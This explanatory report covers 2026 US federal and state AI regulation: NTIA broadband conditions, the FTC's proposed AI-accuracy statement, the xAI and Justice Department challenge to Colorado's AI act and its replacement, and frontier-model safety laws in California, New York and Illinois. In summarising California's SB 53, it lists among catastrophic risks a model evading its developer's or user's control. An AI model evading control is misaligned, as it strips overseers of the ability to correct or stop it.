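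On 3 September, NTIA announced that part of the leftover money would go to homes and businesses that still had no service and had not been eligible in the previous year's bidding. The next day, the agency said more guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). State officials welcomed the extra coverage but had mixed feelings about the new policy. NTIA had only partly kept its promise of guidance by the end of the summer, and it does not appear to have settled whether a state could lose the rest of the money because of its AI laws.

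### California's separate dispute over broadband rules

California also faced a condition on its main BEAD grant, but this one concerned internet providers. On 31 August the administration formally offered the state $1.42 billion to connect 270,000 households and businesses, and gave Governor Newsom until 1 November to accept. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) explains that a term called "Condition 50" would stop California from enforcing many of its broadband rules for 14 years. These include its requirement that providers offer cheap plans to people on low incomes, and its net neutrality law, which bars providers from slowing or blocking lawful internet traffic.

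The condition covers every internet provider that receives BEAD money, even for services the money did not pay for. It also extends to laws that California passes later. Most of the state's grant would go to large companies such as Comcast, AT&T and Verizon.

NTIA added Condition 50 to the programme's terms about a month before Trump signed his AI order, so the condition is not a result of the order. It applies to the money for building networks, while the AI condition would apply to the money left over afterwards.

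A court ruling on Condition 50 could still affect state AI laws, because it might decide how far NTIA can use BEAD grants to stop states from enforcing their own laws. But even if NTIA won, a court could reject the AI condition, because rules for AI developers lack the obvious connection to a broadband programme that rules for internet providers have.

### Why the FCC has not started

Commerce's delay left the FCC "in limbo", as Jung put it in June. The FCC has 90 days to open a proceeding on a disclosure standard after Commerce publishes the list. Because that period has not begun, the FCC has not missed its deadline, and it does not appear to have opened a proceeding early. Even if Commerce had published the list on 1 December, the FCC would have had until 1 March 2027.

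State AI laws had already come up in an older FCC proceeding on obstacles to building broadband networks. A group of state attorneys general and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, each filed comments there in December 2025. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), submitted to the FTC, describes the FCC proceeding as an attempt to preempt state AI policy. The order calls for a separate proceeding, but the FCC's lack of clear authority over AI developers would be a problem in both.

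### The FTC's argument about truthful outputs

The FTC said in April that its policy statement would come out "very soon", but on 1 July it released only a proposal, which both of its commissioners had voted to publish for comment. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank where Jung works, had asked in March for a public comment period. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and the public had until 31 July to respond.

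The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the agency's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out how the agency applies that test to AI:

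1. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems. They therefore tell customers, openly or by implication, that the systems will give the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. People rely on this. The FTC cites one developer's finding that consumers accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time. Unless a company tells them otherwise, they reasonably expect the system to aim for accuracy.
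3. A company that secretly steers its system towards a different goal is therefore likely to deceive them. Its motive does not matter. It might have political aims, fear bad publicity or want to comply with a state law.
4. If a state law requires this kind of steering, it conflicts with the FTC Act and must give way.

FTC (2026) used Colorado as its example when it announced the proposal. It argued that federal law implicitly overrides a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

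Ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, are not enough to make a company liable under this theory. The FTC is concerned with deliberate choices about a system's objectives.

A company can also avoid deception by telling customers that its system puts some other goal ahead of what they ask for or expect. The disclosure has to be clear, prominent and repeated, and standard small print probably won't be enough. Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what would be.

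### Why disclosure weakens the case for preemption

The disclosure option makes the first three steps more reasonable but undermines the fourth. According to the FTC, a developer that adjusts its tool to satisfy a state's discrimination law and prominently tells customers so has probably not deceived them. The developer has also obeyed the state law, so federal and state law do not directly conflict.

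The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in the airbag case, but that decision depended on a federal regulation, and the FTC has no comparable regulation giving developers a right to leave their outputs unadjusted.

Colorado is also a poor example because the FTC seems to describe an act the state had already replaced. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the FTC refers to the state's "recently revised" act. But the duty the FTC describes, to avoid outputs that might have unequal effects, fits the 2024 act much better than the replacement, which is mainly about notices. Sequeira's Stateline report, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), pointed out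 that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the dispute.

The FTC has little enforcement experience to support the theory either. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found in *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) that all but one of the agency's examples were hypothetical. The exception was an ordinary false advertising case about what a company's conversational AI tool could do.

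### Does reducing bias make AI less accurate?

The FTC's theory works only if complying with a discrimination law makes a system less accurate, but sometimes compliance makes it more accurate. EPIC cites the agency's own case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition in its shops. The FTC found that the system harmed customers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino people, and criticised the company for failing to test whether the matches were accurate. Better testing could have reduced both the errors and the discrimination.

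Accuracy and equal approval rates can also conflict. A lending tool might predict repayment equally well for two groups, one of which has lower incomes and so defaults more often. If the developer lowers the required score for that group until approval rates are equal, the tool will approve some people it expects to default. The FTC's theory fits this kind of case best. Even then, the customer that might be deceived is the lender, which probably knows about the state's discrimination law because it has to obey it too.

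The National Consumer Law Center, which represents people on low incomes, accuses the FTC of treating all efforts to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy (*Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*). This somewhat overstates the proposal, which targets undisclosed steering. But the FTC does need to distinguish correcting a system's errors from overriding its accurate predictions, because a company trying to follow the policy would need to know which it was doing.

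"Accurate" is harder to define for a chatbot. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and answer usefully, so every chatbot on the market has been steered in some way. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems. Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether a tax is fair, also have no single correct answer.

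### Objections from the left and the right

EPIC first objects that only Congress can authorise the preemption of state AI laws, so the FTC cannot preempt them with a policy statement. The FTC could reply that the FTC Act itself preempts these laws, and that the statement only explains how the agency reads the Act. That reply is legally possible, but the FTC would have to persuade a court that Congress displaced state AI laws with a general ban on deception that does not mention AI.

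EPIC also argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination, so obeying them cannot be deceptive. This is persuasive for a customer in the state that passed the law, but less so for a customer in Texas whose chatbot gives different answers because of a Colorado rule. EPIC also thinks discriminatory systems probably violate Section 5, because they cause serious harm that people cannot reasonably avoid. If so, the FTC would be discouraging companies from preventing a practice that its own statute prohibits.

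Other critics are more worried about free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two other organisations filed joint comments asking the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, wrote that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) develop this objection in the most detail in *Comments of TechFreedom*, even though Jung supports federal preemption. They argue that most chatbot answers are not commercial speech. The FTC has never policed noncommercial speech for objectivity, they say, even though encyclopedia publishers promised accuracy and impartiality for decades. In 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News was deceiving viewers with the slogan "Fair and Balanced", because doing so would have meant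 judging the news itself. In 2024, when Texas wanted to correct what it saw as bias against conservatives on social media, the Supreme Court held that governments may not decide "the right balance of private expression".

The FTC admits in a footnote that the line between bias and accuracy "may be difficult to draw". Szóka and colleagues reply that the line is clear, because the 2024 ruling told governments not to correct bias in private expression. They add that the agency cannot enforce a promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective. They also consider the disclosures the FTC would accept to be compelled speech.

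The argument that a chatbot's answers are protected speech could also hurt the states. If it is right, a state law that requires a developer to change those answers faces much the same objection as the FTC's policy. The administration could then challenge the law directly under the First Amendment, without claiming that it causes deception.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with the administration that the patchwork of state AI laws is a problem. But in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer oppose what they call "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. They want the FTC to focus on state laws that obstruct interstate commerce, and Congress to write the national framework. A future FTC with different politics could presumably use the same theory against AI companies that conservatives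 like.

### The best case for the FTC

The FTC's supporters can point out that the agency is applying an old rule to a new product. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes the proposal as relying on the standard deception test and on AI companies' own marketing. If a company sells a tool as the most accurate available and secretly designs it to do something else, customers have a fair complaint, whatever the company's politics. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, told the FTC in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people now use them for financial, legal and medical help.

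Even TechFreedom accepts part of this. Szóka and colleagues agree that a chatbot could deceive a user who asks for product advice if the answer depends on a hidden payment. They also describe a 2021 case about a book on diabetes, in which a federal court refused to judge the book's untested medical theories but found two claims in its advertising misleading.

The FTC would therefore have a stronger case when a developer breaks a specific promise that the agency can check. If a developer advertised that its hiring tool ranked applicants only by predicted performance, but the tool also adjusted rankings by age or sex, the agency could test that claim without deciding what counts as political bias. A general promise to be helpful and accurate is much harder to enforce. But a policy limited to specific promises would give the FTC little reason to override state laws, because the developer could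 correct its advertising.

The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version of the statement. Broadband Breakfast still called it "proposed" on 29 November. A final statement would not bind the courts, but a developer sued by a state could cite it in arguing that federal law overrides the state's claim. A court might then rule on that argument even if the FTC never brought a case.

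## April to December 2026: the Colorado lawsuit and the law that replaced the one attacked

On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department asked to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado two weeks earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. On 27 April a federal court ordered Colorado not to enforce its 2024 AI act, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower replacement. These events were less of a victory for Trump's order than they appear, because the court only approved a pause that both sides had requested, and Colorado's leaders had wanted to rewrite the act for almost two years.

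### What the 2024 act required

Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 in less than a month in the spring of 2024. The act's supporters wanted companies to check in advance for unintended discrimination. For example, a lender's system might learn from old decisions to mark down applicants from postcodes where most residents belong to one ethnic group, and the rejected applicants would not know why. *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (Manny for Colorado, 2024), a press release on a sponsor's campaign site, promised "reasonable standards for transparency and accountability".

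Most of the act applied to "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in one. These decisions affect a person's access to education, jobs, financial services, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. For example, a system that scores job applications would count as high-risk.

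Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. It therefore covered disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others.

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. According to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), courts were to presume that a developer had used reasonable care if it met certain other requirements of the act, though the state could try to prove otherwise.

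The act required developers to tell their business customers about their training data, the known risks of discrimination and how they had tested for them. Developers also had to publish a summary of how they managed those risks. If they learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, they had 90 days to inform the state attorney general. Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy and carry out impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data and potential to discriminate. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of $20,000 for each violation.

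### Two years of second thoughts

Polis signed the act in May 2024 "with reservations". xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes his signing statement at length because he had made several of the company's arguments in it. He worried about a patchwork of state rules, and he objected that the act regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", whereas laws against discrimination usually prohibit intentional conduct.

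Less than four weeks later Polis promised to revise the act, in a joint statement with Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez. All three are Democrats. Revising it took much longer than they expected:

- **May 2025:** Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three Democratic members of Congress asked state legislators to postpone the act from February 2026 to January 2027.
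- **August 2025:** Weiser called the act "really problematic". Legislators considered a bill to replace most of it with lighter transparency rules, but agreed only to postpone it to 30 June 2026.
- **October 2025:** Polis set up a working group to review the act.
- **March 2026:** The working group published a draft replacement that dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and required developers to disclose less.

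Weiser had doubts about the act, but after Trump signed his order in December 2025, Weiser said he would challenge the order if the administration withheld federal money from Colorado because of the act.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Weiser in federal court in Colorado on 9 April 2026, when no legislator had yet introduced the working group's draft. The company makes Grok, a general-purpose chatbot. It does not approve loans or hire people for others, but it said that the act covered Grok because customers can use it to screen CVs or help process mortgage applications. It asked the court to declare the act unconstitutional on several grounds.

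xAI argued mainly on free speech grounds, saying that designing Grok involves expressive choices, much like editing a newspaper, and that Colorado was forcing it to build the state's views about fairness into the product. It also objected to having to make statements about algorithmic discrimination, which it considers a contested political subject. NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, made similar arguments in support of the suit.

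The objection to the disclosures was probably stronger than the objection to the duty of care. The Ninth Circuit has blocked other laws that made companies assess contested risks, and Colorado wanted developers to publicly describe their systems' risks of discrimination. But the duty of care applied to Grok only when someone used it in decisions such as hiring and lending. A lender that rejects an applicant because of her race usually can't escape discrimination law by arguing that the rejection was speech.

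xAI also relied on the dormant Commerce Clause. The company has its headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado, and it complained that the act would apply if a system affected even one Colorado resident, wherever that person was. After the Supreme Court's pork decision, an effect on business in other states is not enough to defeat a state law, so this claim faced long odds.

xAI also argued that the act was too vague for companies to know what it required. It criticised the phrase "reasonable care", but courts have applied that standard in injury cases for generations. It had a stronger objection to the definition of a substantial factor, which included using AI to generate "any content" that became a basis for a decision. If a manager read a chatbot's summary of a CV before choosing whom to interview, the chatbot might have counted as a high-risk system.

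Finally, the company claimed that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to give everyone "the equal protection of the laws". The Justice Department based its own case on this clause.

### The federal argument about equal protection

The department's complaint relied on neither of the grounds that Trump's order had suggested, interstate commerce and existing federal regulations, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The reason may be procedural, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join a private lawsuit about equal protection if it concerns race, sex or certain other characteristics and is of general public importance. Andy Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, notes that the department would find it harder to bring such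 cases without a private company as plaintiff.

The department announced its move in strongly political terms. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads its Civil Rights Division, said states could not make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", as the Justice Department (2026) reported. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. Behind the rhetoric was a serious legal argument, which xAI set out in more detail:

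1. A state may not treat people differently because of their race unless it passes strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court applies this test even to policies meant to help disadvantaged groups, as it did in 2023 when it rejected Harvard's use of race in admissions.
2. Colorado required companies to guard against unintentional disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination.
3. To reduce a disparate impact, a company has to compare the results for different groups and adjust its system until they are closer. The state was therefore pushing companies to take race and sex into account.
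4. The act made an exception for systems used only to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It therefore tolerated unequal treatment for purposes the state approved of.
5. Colorado could not justify this. The Supreme Court has held that remedying discrimination in society at large is not a compelling interest, and Colorado's legislators had made no findings about particular discrimination by AI systems.

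The best reply is that preventing disparate impact does not require a company to treat any individual differently because of race. A lender can correct faulty data, or drop a factor such as the applicant's postcode if it does not make predictions more accurate. If two models predict repayment equally well, the lender can choose the one that produces the smaller gap between groups. In each case, the same rules apply to every applicant. Colorado's definition also covered only "unlawful" impact, so the act mostly required companies to take care to avoid what other laws already prohibited.

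Federal law contains similar duties. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court held that an employer could break the law by using a test that excluded far more Black applicants than white ones and had no connection to the job. Congress later wrote that rule into statute, and in 2015 the Court allowed disparate impact claims in housing cases. If a duty to avoid disparate impact were unconstitutional in itself, these federal rules could be struck down too.

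The argument could still succeed. In the housing case the Court warned that disparate impact rules must not push companies into using racial quotas, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that such rules would eventually conflict with equal protection. The present Court is more sceptical of race-conscious policies than the one that decided *Griggs*. A company might also decide that equalising results by group was the safest way to avoid a penalty, even if the act did not strictly require it.

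The exception for diversity was harder for Colorado to defend. The state could have argued that the exception only let companies widen a pool, for instance by advertising a job in more places, and did not let them favour anyone who had already applied. But the text mentions customers as well as applicants, and a lender could expand its pool of customers by approving people it would otherwise reject. Even so, a court that objected to the exception might have struck down only that part of the act. Companies would then have had to guard against discrimination even when it was meant to increase diversity, which xAI did not want.

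### What the court ordered

No judge ruled on any of this. On the day the Justice Department asked to join the case, Weiser and the plaintiffs filed a joint motion to suspend it. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes the motion, in which Weiser said he would write no rules until the legislative session ended and did not intend to enforce the act until the rules were complete. He therefore gave up little by agreeing to a pause. He and xAI had filed an earlier version of the motion without the Justice Department, so they could probably have reached a deal without it.

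Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the joint motion on 27 April. His reasons, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), were practical: a pause would save the parties money, xAI did not oppose it, and it was in the public interest. The two-page order does not discuss whether the act was constitutional. It has three main effects:

- Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. This applies to the 2024 act and to any replacement passed in the same legislative session.
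- xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules.
- All other deadlines in the case are on hold until the court rules on the request.

Published accounts of the order differ. Jung wrote that the AI Litigation Task Force "won its first legal challenge" and that the court "fully blocked enforcement". Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls the order a temporary restraining order. Judges normally grant such an order in an emergency, after considering whether the plaintiff is likely to win, but Chung made no finding about that. Jung is right about the practical effect, because only Weiser could enforce the act and the order protects every company, not only xAI. But the task force did not win a legal argument, so it cannot cite the order as a precedent against another state's law.

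### Old duties and new ones

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, four days after Chung's order. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the category of high-risk AI and regulates "automated decision-making technology", which uses personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations and similar outputs about people.

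| Subject | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one | Those whose output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk policies and impact assessments | Required of deployers | None |
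| What developers tell business customers | Training data, risks of discrimination, and how they tested for and reduced them | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits and risks, and instructions for human review |
| What developers tell the public and the state | A public summary, and reports of discrimination to the attorney general | No routine reports, but they must keep records for three years |
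| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | The main reasons, and the system's part in the decision | A plain description of the decision and the system's part in it, within 30 days |
| Challenging the decision | Correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
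| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem until 2030 |

The new law is mainly about explaining decisions, while the old one tried to prevent bad ones. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC, the privacy group that opposed the FTC's policy statement, complained that the rewrite removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The new law does not require companies to test their systems for discrimination, though the risk of a lawsuit under older laws gives them some reason to.

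Some industries have further exemptions. Holland & Knight (2026) lists special provisions for insurers, creditors, educational institutions, healthcare organisations and makers of medical devices. The earlier act lacked these provisions or treated them less fully. Most of these organisations already follow other rules on privacy or fairness. The law also does not cover general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit using them that way.

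The replacement law is tougher than the original in a few places. Anyone conducting a human review must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must consider the original evidence and may not simply defer to the software. The law also stops a developer or deployer from using a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. This could matter a good deal to a small employer or lender, because large software companies can often dictate terms to their customers.

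### What each law would do for a rejected loan applicant

Suppose Maria, a nurse in Denver, applies to an online lender for a loan. The lender's software rejects her because her credit file wrongly shows a missed payment.

Under the 2024 act, the lender would have had to tell Maria that it was using a high-risk AI system. After rejecting her, it would have had to give her the main reasons, explain how much the software contributed to the decision and identify the data it used. She could have corrected the error and appealed, and a person would have reviewed the decision if that was technically feasible.

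Under the 2026 act, the lender can put its advance notice behind a link next to the application form. After rejecting Maria, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. If she asks, it must give her details such as the name of the software's developer and the sources of her data, if it has them. She can have the missed payment removed, but the law gives her no right to correct the credit score. She can also ask for human review, but the lender may refuse if review would not be commercially reasonable.

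Maria would lose less from the change than many other people would. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles rejected borrowers to specific reasons, and the new state law lets a lender send a single notice that satisfies both laws. People rejected by software for a job or a flat generally have no equivalent federal right, so the weaker state requirement matters more to them.

The difference between the laws is much larger if the software is biased. Suppose Maria's file is correct, but the system rejects women more often than men who are equally likely to repay. The 2024 act would have required both the lender and the developer to take reasonable care to find and reduce this bias, and Weiser could have penalised them for failing to. The 2026 act doesn't require either company to look for it.

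Maria could still sue under older discrimination laws. But she would first need to discover the pattern, and an explanation of her own rejection would not show her how the lender treated other applicants. If she won, the court would divide liability between the lender and the developer according to each one's fault. Neither act lets her sue over a missing notice or a poor explanation.

### Why Colorado rewrote the act

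The timing suggests that the lawsuit did not cause the rewrite. The working group had proposed removing the duty to prevent discrimination more than three weeks before xAI sued, and legislators had considered a similar change in August 2025, four months before Trump's order. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* shows that the March draft already contained details kept in the final law, such as keeping records for three years and letting the attorney general adapt the required explanations to different industries.

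The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had already criticised the bill in 2024, and Polis shared many of their concerns when he signed it. Even Rodriguez later called the 2024 act "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time (CBS News, 2026).

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) gives federal pressure a larger role. It says that concern about overregulation, reflected in Trump's preemption efforts and a European agreement to delay the EU's AI Act, led Colorado to create the working group that recommended the changes. But Polis set up the group in October 2025, before both Trump's December order and the European agreement of May 2026, so neither could have prompted it. Federal hostility to state AI laws may still have had some influence, because Congress had already debated the moratorium.

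The order and the lawsuit may still have helped the bill pass. Legislators had twice failed to agree on a revision in 2025, but in 2026 they passed one in under two weeks with hardly any opposition. The prospect of a long court case against the federal government could have persuaded supporters of the old act to compromise. However, legislators were also under pressure because the act was due to take effect on 30 June and the session ended in mid-May. Weiser's promise not to enforce the act removed much of that urgency and could have given them an excuse to postpone it again. They replaced it instead, which suggests that most of them wanted to by then.

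### What remains of the Colorado case

The case is on hold, and no court has ruled on the merits of either act. The 2024 act apparently came into force on 30 June 2026, because the new law does not repeal it until 1 January 2027. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. Chung's order prevented him from doing so anyway. The first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination therefore seems to have been in force for six months without anyone enforcing it.

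The next step depends on the state's rules, which the Colorado Attorney General's Office filed in draft on 11 August. The draft covers both the new act and a separate chatbot safety law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. According to Byte Back (2026), the draft would clarify some of the new act's vaguer terms, including when software "materially influences" a decision and what counts as meaningful human review. It would also extend duties to "midstream" developers.

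The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. If he adopts them that day, xAI will have until 29 January to ask for an injunction, and the court might take weeks or months to decide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that the case could delay the new law. Under Chung's order, the law can take effect on 1 January, but the state cannot penalise violations that occur before the pause ends. If Maria's lender ignored its duties in a decision on 2 January, the attorney general could never penalise it for that under the new act.

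xAI would have to rewrite much of its complaint before going on. The duty to prevent disparate impact and the exception for diversity have both gone, and with them the basis of the Justice Department's case. The new act does confirm that companies can be liable under existing discrimination laws, but an attack on that would really be an attack on those older laws.

The free speech claim is also weaker, because developers now mostly have to give business customers facts about a product, such as its intended uses and the types of data behind it. They may withhold trade secrets. Part of the claim remains, since describing a system's "known risks" still involves some judgement.

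xAI may also have trouble showing that the new act affects it. The company's terms for ordinary Grok users already prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about people, which probably puts that version outside the law. Its terms for business customers contain no such express ban, and xAI says that some of those customers use Grok in healthcare, legal services and finance. It could therefore argue that the business version is still covered. But the state could reply that a developer has disclosure duties only if it marketed, configured or sold its product for these decisions.

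### xAI's other lawsuit, in California

xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data, is further along and could affect more states. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, explains that the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. Colorado's new law largely avoids this objection by protecting such secrets and by requiring developers to inform their customers instead of the public.

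In March, Judge Bernal declined to suspend the California law. The decision addressed xAI's constitutional arguments, which the Colorado order did not, but only to decide whether xAI was likely to win. If xAI wins its appeal to the Ninth Circuit, that court's ruling would bind federal trial courts in California and the circuit's other states. Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, whose judges could find the reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

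The clearest court defeats for state AI laws still come from private free speech lawsuits over election deepfakes in California and Hawaii, whose plaintiffs did not need a new federal theory or the president's order. If the task force wants a precedent it can use against many states, the First Amendment looks more promising than the equal protection argument it chose in Colorado, because far more state AI laws require companies to disclose information than to prevent disparate impact.

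## May to December 2026: Illinois, California and New York set rules for the largest developers

Three states had passed laws on frontier developers by July 2026, and these laws consist mostly of disclosure requirements. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois postponed its two most demanding requirements until 2028. The three laws share so much text that some lawyers think the states have created a national standard without Congress.

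### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

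The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
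- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan describes how the company decides whether a model could be this dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages models it uses only internally. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. If it materially changes the plan, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

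With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Frontier developers with less revenue have fewer duties. They must publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but the law's fines do not apply to them.

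SB 53 also protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing these risks. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal officials or their own managers about a serious danger or a violation of the law. If a safety researcher sues over her dismissal and proves that her disclosure contributed to it, the company must show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

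These rules are milder than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists what the legislature left out of SB 53, including a "kill switch" for shutting down a model, strict liability for developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois copied most of it, but both chose the 72-hour deadline that California had dropped.

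### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature originally wrote a different law. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with legislators, and she signed the new version on 27 March 2026.

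The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now closely follows California's SB 53. The two laws cover the same companies, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required safety plans and transparency reports identical. They nearly are, but New York requires the plan to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, a phrase California's law does not use.

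New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

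The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York rely on the state's general protections. In September, Attorney General Letitia James publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

Illinois combined the two models and added an audit requirement that neither has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes, but the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes. Within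 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. Regulators in California and New York depend largely on a company's own reports to know whether it is following its safety plan, while in Illinois someone outside the company will have checked.

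Illinois put off one other requirement, the safety plan, until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Registration and whistleblower protection begin in January 2027. The act gives no later date for incident reports, so they appear to be required from then too.

| Subject | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
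| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
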